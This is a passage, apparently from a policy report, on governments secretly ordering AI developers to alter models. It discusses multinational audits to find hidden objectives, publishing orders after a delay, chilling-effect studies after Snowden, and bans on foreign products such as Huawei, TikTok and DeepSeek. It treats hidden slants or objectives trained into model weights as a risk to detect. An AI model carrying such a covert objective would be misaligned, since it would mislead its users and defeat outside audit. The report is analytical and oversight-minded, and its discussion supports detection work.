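An order in one country does not usually bind an auditor in another. If a developer gave the same access to auditors in the United States, Germany, Japan, Brazil and India, for example, any one of those governments would need help from the other four to silence all the auditors.

More auditors would also improve the odds of finding a hidden objective. If each of the five had an independent 15% chance of finding one, there would be about a 56% chance that at least one succeeded. The real figure would be lower, because the auditors would use similar methods and see the same files from the developer.

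The developer's home government could still block the plan by cutting off the auditors' access. The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models, for example, would have shut out four of those five auditors. Allied governments might also cooperate to keep a secret, as the United States and West Germany did over Crypto AG.

A developer could partly guard against this by promising in advance to release only models with at least four of the five signatures. If the signatures stopped, customers would know something was wrong even if nobody could explain it. But as with a canary, a court might decide that deliberately withholding a signature broke the secrecy order.

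### Publishing orders afterwards

A legislature could require that, after a fixed period of, say, three years, the government publish every order to alter a product unless a judge approved an extension. This would not protect users while an order was secret, but officials would have to assume that their successors or opponents would eventually read it, and researchers would learn which models to examine. The US government already does something similar with surveillance rulings, such as the 2022 opinion on section 702, which it released in redacted form a year later.

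Secrecy can last much longer without a firm limit. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company, received a national security letter in 2004 and could not publish its full contents until 2015. A judge who hears only from the government might also keep extending the secrecy period, so the company should have a right to argue for publication.

Publishing an order late is more useful if the evidence survives. Illinois will require developers to keep unredacted audit reports for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards. Neither Illinois's law nor California's requires them to keep old weights or training data. An order to alter a model should therefore require the developer to store sealed copies of the model from before and after the change, so that researchers can compare them when the order becomes public.

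## Evidence on user trust and international competition

If a secret order to alter an AI product became public, users might confide less in the product and foreign customers might stop buying it. The closest test came in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA was collecting data held by Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other American companies. People seem to have read and searched a little less about sensitive subjects afterwards, while most foreign customers kept buying American services. Governments have reacted more strongly. Several have excluded foreign products because of what another state could order, with little or no public proof that it had ordered anything.

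### What people read and searched for after June 2013

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃s + error

Y is the number of views in month t, D is 0 before June 2013 and 1 afterwards, and s is the number of months since then. β₂ measures any sudden fall in views, and β₃ measures any change in their trend.

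The model estimated an immediate fall of over 30%. Views of the article on Hamas had surged during two wars in Gaza, so Penney also ran the model without it. The immediate fall was then just under 25%, and the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a decline of about 26,000 a month. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15% that June, which leaves roughly ten percentage points that the disclosures could explain.

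Penney compared the most sensitive of these articles with others that readers had less reason to avoid. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as "bridge", fell by 2%. After he corrected for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last, views fell by 7% for articles on security agencies and 25% for the terrorism articles. Without that correction, the gap was much narrower, with falls of 19% and 26%.

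The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's analysis in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to challenge it. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) points out that views of the articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the Snowden disclosures in June. The Boston Marathon bombing in April may explain the peak. Because Penney's model allows for only one break, in June, an earlier decline would appear to be an effect of the disclosures. Salzberg also found no long-term decline in data up to 2018. The judge noted that Penney's data ended before Wikimedia filed its suit, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Judge dismisses Wikimedia case against NSA over Upstream surveillance*.

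Penney also counted only desktop views of the terrorism articles while readers were moving to phones, as The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all devices, so they could keep growing while desktop reading shrank. This weakens his evidence for a lasting decline more than his evidence for a sudden drop.

The Google evidence is somewhat stronger. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term, for example on how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend. The paper then tested whether searches for riskier terms fell relative to searches for safer ones after 6 June, allowing for each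 term's usual popularity and for differences between countries and weeks.

Searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting someone in trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the disclosures. Marthews and Tucker found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the disclosures had happened in June 2012, so an ordinary summer dip probably doesn't explain the fall. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might embarrass them in front of a friend.

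The size of the fall is uncertain. Tucker put it at about 5% for the United States in an earlier summary, published in Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014). Google publishes only a relative index, so nobody outside the company can say how many fewer searches people made. The statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), called the change small but definite, and described a headline claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as "a wild exaggeration".

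Both studies measured the effect of publicity about surveillance, because the NSA had been collecting the data for years without any visible change in what people looked up. A secret order to log chatbot conversations would therefore deter nobody until it leaked. A false rumour of such an order might deter people as much as a true one.

### What people say about chatbots and what they do

People generally say they care about who can read their chats. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents called chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents rated it as more sensitive than email and disagreed that their chats would stay private. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of American women seeking sexual and reproductive health information, six interviewees recognised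 that officials could obtain their conversations by subpoena.

Users' behaviour is less cautious. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reports interviews in which almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. A few stuck to typing because they thought they would reveal more by voice. The findings rely on participants' own accounts, and the study was not about governments.

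Penney later presented internet users with hypothetical cases in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, and government surveillance and personal legal threats deterred them most. The survey measured what people expected to do, and people tend to overestimate how careful they would be.

The 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep deleted ChatGPT conversations was probably the best opportunity to observe real behaviour. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 500 million that spring, before the order, to 800 million in October, just after it ended. The order didn't drive people away, but they may have asked fewer sensitive questions even as total use grew. In 2013, total Google searches kept rising while risky ones fell. Only OpenAI has the records to check whether something similar happened with ChatGPT.

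A second opportunity came in September 2026, when police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities itself. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 policy documents from six American AI companies and found that none gave the specific facts that would lead the company to report a user. Users therefore have to guess what is safe to type, and some may avoid subjects that no company would report.

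There is much less evidence on steering. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people stop using a chatbot, or just discount its answers, after learning that a government has shaped those answers. The reaction could easily differ from the reaction to logging, because leaving out a name can limit what logging reveals but doesn't help a user who suspects a slant and doesn't know which answers to distrust.

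### The cloud losses that analysts forecast in 2013

Two months after Snowden's first disclosures, ITIF, a think tank funded partly by technology companies, forecast that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion in sales over three years. ITIF assumed that they would lose 10 to 20% of the foreign market to rivals, and it drew on a survey by an industry group, the Cloud Security Alliance. In that survey, 56% of members outside the United States said they would be less likely to use an American provider. An analyst at Forrester, a firm that sells market research to technology companies, thought the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016 if American customers reacted too. Forrester later cut its estimate to $47 billion.

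American companies lost some foreign business after the 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance. The German government ended a contract with Verizon in 2014. Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a deal worth $4.5 billion, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined the American bid. Cisco's orders from Brazil fell by a quarter in late 2013, though a weak economy probably contributed.

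But American cloud companies grew quickly. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. European providers should have gained most from distrust of American ones, but their share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, and has stayed at about that level. The American companies might have grown even faster without Snowden's disclosures, so these figures don't rule out a loss of several billion dollars. However, they make it very unlikely that anywhere near 56% of foreign customers acted on their survey answers.

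American companies also spent money to keep those customers. They encrypted the traffic between their data centres, built more data centres in Europe and fought some government demands in court. Estimates of lost sales do not include those costs.

### Australia after the 2018 law

The evidence on Australia's Assistance and Access Act is thinner and comes mostly from its opponents. The Internet Society, which campaigns for strong encryption, paid a consultancy to study the law's economic effects. The consultants reported in 2021 that the law could do significant harm. Their best-known figure was one multinational's estimate that the law would cost it about A$1 billion. They could not calculate a total for the industry because few companies gave numbers.

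Individual companies complained too. The email service Fastmail told parliament that it was losing customers over the law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that customers abroad were telling him they no longer felt comfortable keeping data in Australia. Both companies wanted parliament to change the law, so they had reason to stress the damage.

Investment in Australian data centres shows little sign of harm from the law. Microsoft announced A$5 billion in 2023, and Amazon A$20 billion in 2025. Much of that capacity is for Australian customers, who are subject to Australian law wherever they buy. The law may have done more harm to small exporters like Fastmail, whose foreign customers can switch to a provider in another country within an afternoon.

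### Banning a product for what a state could order

Australia had already cited another country's power to compel companies as a reason for a ban. In August 2018, less than four months before it passed its own law, its government excluded Huawei from 5G networks. Officials ruled out suppliers likely to face "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflicted with Australian law, without naming Huawei or accusing it of spying. China's National Intelligence Law was the obvious concern.

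Suppliers have difficulty passing such a test because it concerns the law of their home country. Huawei had let British specialists inspect its source code for years. In 2019 the specialists reported serious engineering faults, but Britain's cyber security centre did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Britain still ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks in 2020, mainly because American sanctions had made the company's supply of chips unreliable.

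The United States made a similar argument about Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. When the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove its products in 2017, it cited Russian laws that let intelligence agencies compel the company's help. Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer, so a secret order could do a lot of damage. Kaspersky moved some customers' data to Switzerland and opened centres where governments could inspect its code, but the Commerce Department still banned new sales to American customers in 2024.

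The Supreme Court accepted this kind of reasoning in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The government argued that China could obtain the data of 170 million American users and covertly manipulate what they saw. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to compel it to hand over data. The justices unanimously upheld the law. They thought Congress could reasonably infer the risk from Chinese law and China's past conduct, and they did not ask for proof that China had already compelled TikTok to hand over data.

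The justices relied on the risk to data and left aside the argument about manipulation. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". The ruling is therefore good authority for excluding a chatbot because a foreign state could read users' conversations, but much weaker authority for excluding one because that state could slant its answers. The government delayed enforcement until January 2026, when a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American app.

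American companies have faced the same objection. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main agreement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because of section 702. Irish regulators fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for continuing its transfers. A new agreement has since replaced the old one, but doubts remain. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never have to hand French data to American authorities.

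Many governments have restricted DeepSeek. Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries barred officials from using it in February 2025. The Czech government did the same in July, citing the company's duty to cooperate with the Chinese state.

| Product | Who excluded it | Public evidence of misuse by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei 5G equipment | Australia, 2018; Britain, 2020 | Disputed press reports; British inspectors found bad engineering |
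| Kaspersky software | United States, 2017 and 2024 | Press reports that Russian spies used it to find secret files, which the company denied knowing about |
| TikTok | United States, under a 2024 law | None conclusive; ByteDance staff did track journalists |
| Transfers of data to American companies | EU court, 2020 | Snowden's documents |
| DeepSeek's app | Several governments, 2025 | None conclusive; regulators found transfers to China |

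Most of the restrictions on DeepSeek apply to its app and hosted service, which send data to China. They do little about its published weights, which anyone can run on their own hardware. Microsoft, for example, bans its staff from using the app but offers customers a DeepSeek model hosted on its own servers. This hosting removes the risk that a Chinese agency will order DeepSeek to log those customers' conversations. But any slant trained into the weights remains unless the new host finds it and trains it out.

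### Nvidia and location checks

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export controls. The regulator pointed to proposals in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, but it published no technical evidence that the H20 had any such feature.

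Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". In a post the next week, its security chief also argued against adding such features in future and compared them with the Clipper chip of the 1990s. Chinese regulators later discouraged companies from buying the H20. They also wanted those companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell how much the security concern mattered.

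The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported, so that officials could detect smuggling. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

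The White House backed exploring location checks for AI chips in its 2025 AI plan. Nvidia has built location software, but customers can choose whether to install it. The bill to require these checks does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and existing export rules do not generally require them.

A public location requirement for chips would be compelled but not hidden, and a timing check need not give anyone access to data or a way to turn the chip off. But a foreign buyer would have to trust that it doesn't, and may suspect that a government able to order one feature openly has ordered another in secret.

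### How buyers reacted to the June 2026 suspension

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models gave foreign customers a different reason to worry, because they lost access without warning. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government and said that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly affected its business, according to HSF Kramer (2026). The law firm also noted that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. The controls may therefore lead Anthropic to collect more data about all its users.

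Lawyers told clients to prepare for another suspension. Baker McKenzie suggested spreading work across several models, though it said this could be costly and inefficient. The firm had already seen urgent calls from European commentators for home-built AI. In Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), Stefanie Kam of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore said that companies could adapt to a narrow order but that a sweeping one "risks pushing innovation offshore while China advances". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the suspension "an effective advertisement" for other countries to develop their own AI.

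These are predictions, and no published spending figures appear to show that they came true. The suspension was a poor test of them. Fable 5 had only just launched and was back within three weeks, so few customers had built much that depended on it.

Spending on alternatives was already rising. In February 2026, the research firm Gartner forecast that spending on "sovereign" cloud services, which keep data and control within a country or region, would grow by about a third that year to $80 billion. The European Union had announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres a year earlier. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models had grown from almost no use in late 2024 to nearly 30% of use in some weeks of 2025.

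To separate the effect of the suspension from these trends, researchers would need to compare customers who lost access with similar ones who did not. OpenRouter's data might allow this comparison for small developers. Large companies and governments sign multiyear contracts, so any change in their spending might not be visible until 2027 or later.

### Why states keep powers that cost their companies sales

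Each state gains from its own secret access to products and loses when foreign buyers assume that it has such access. Let B be the value of a secret change to the state, p the chance that someone exposes it, and L the extra sales that the country's companies would lose after exposure. If the state counted all those costs, it would make the change only when

B > pL

A state that already has a bad reputation has less reason to hold back, because its buyers' existing suspicion reduces L, the loss from exposure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a change is worth $100 million to a state, exposure would cost its companies $2 billion, and the chance of exposure is 10%. The expected cost is $200 million, so the state should hold back. But if the most cautious buyers have already left because the law permits such changes, exposure would cost only another $500 million. The expected cost then falls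 to $50 million, and the change becomes worthwhile.

States probably give too little weight to lost sales, because an intelligence agency gets the benefit of a secret change while companies and their shareholders bear most of the loss. Tucker wrote in 2014 that surveillance might come at the expense of American technology firms' profits. The agency may also be the only part of the government that knows about the change, in which case trade officials cannot argue against it.

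A state's power to compel hidden objectives in AI products makes foreign buyers trust those products less even if the state never uses it, because buyers cannot tell whether it has. A company's denial doesn't help much, since a company under a non-disclosure duty might issue the same one. The state could repeal the power or let outsiders check the products, but either would limit what its agencies can do. Rival governments also have a reason to encourage suspicion, because banning foreign products helps their own companies, so a ban is weak evidence that the banned product is unsafe.

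### How much price and quality outweigh suspicion

Buyers usually do not heavily punish suppliers they suspect. If they did, states might eventually decide that these powers were not worth keeping. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and Huawei had helped equip, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union denied it, and the next year the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei. Iran had similarly gone back to Crypto AG.

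AI customers seem to make similar choices. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Airbnb could run the weights on servers it trusted, which reduced the risk of its data being logged, but it still accepted whatever Alibaba had trained into them.

Even bans often cost a company less revenue than one might expect. Kaspersky reported record worldwide revenue for 2024, the year the United States banned new sales of its products. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, mostly because American sanctions cut off the chips it needed for phones. Revenue from its network business, which the 5G bans affected directly, fell by only about 7%.

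Governments, armed forces and operators of critical networks are the main exception, because a single betrayal by a supplier could do them far more harm than a lower price would do them good. The United States has committed nearly $5 billion to help small telecoms companies replace working Huawei and ZTE equipment. These buyers can also impose their choice on others through bans and procurement rules. An AI company that mainly serves consumers and small businesses would probably lose little if customers suspected that its government could alter its models. A company that hoped to sell to foreign ministries could lose most of that market because of the same suspicion, even if its government never ordered it to change a model.
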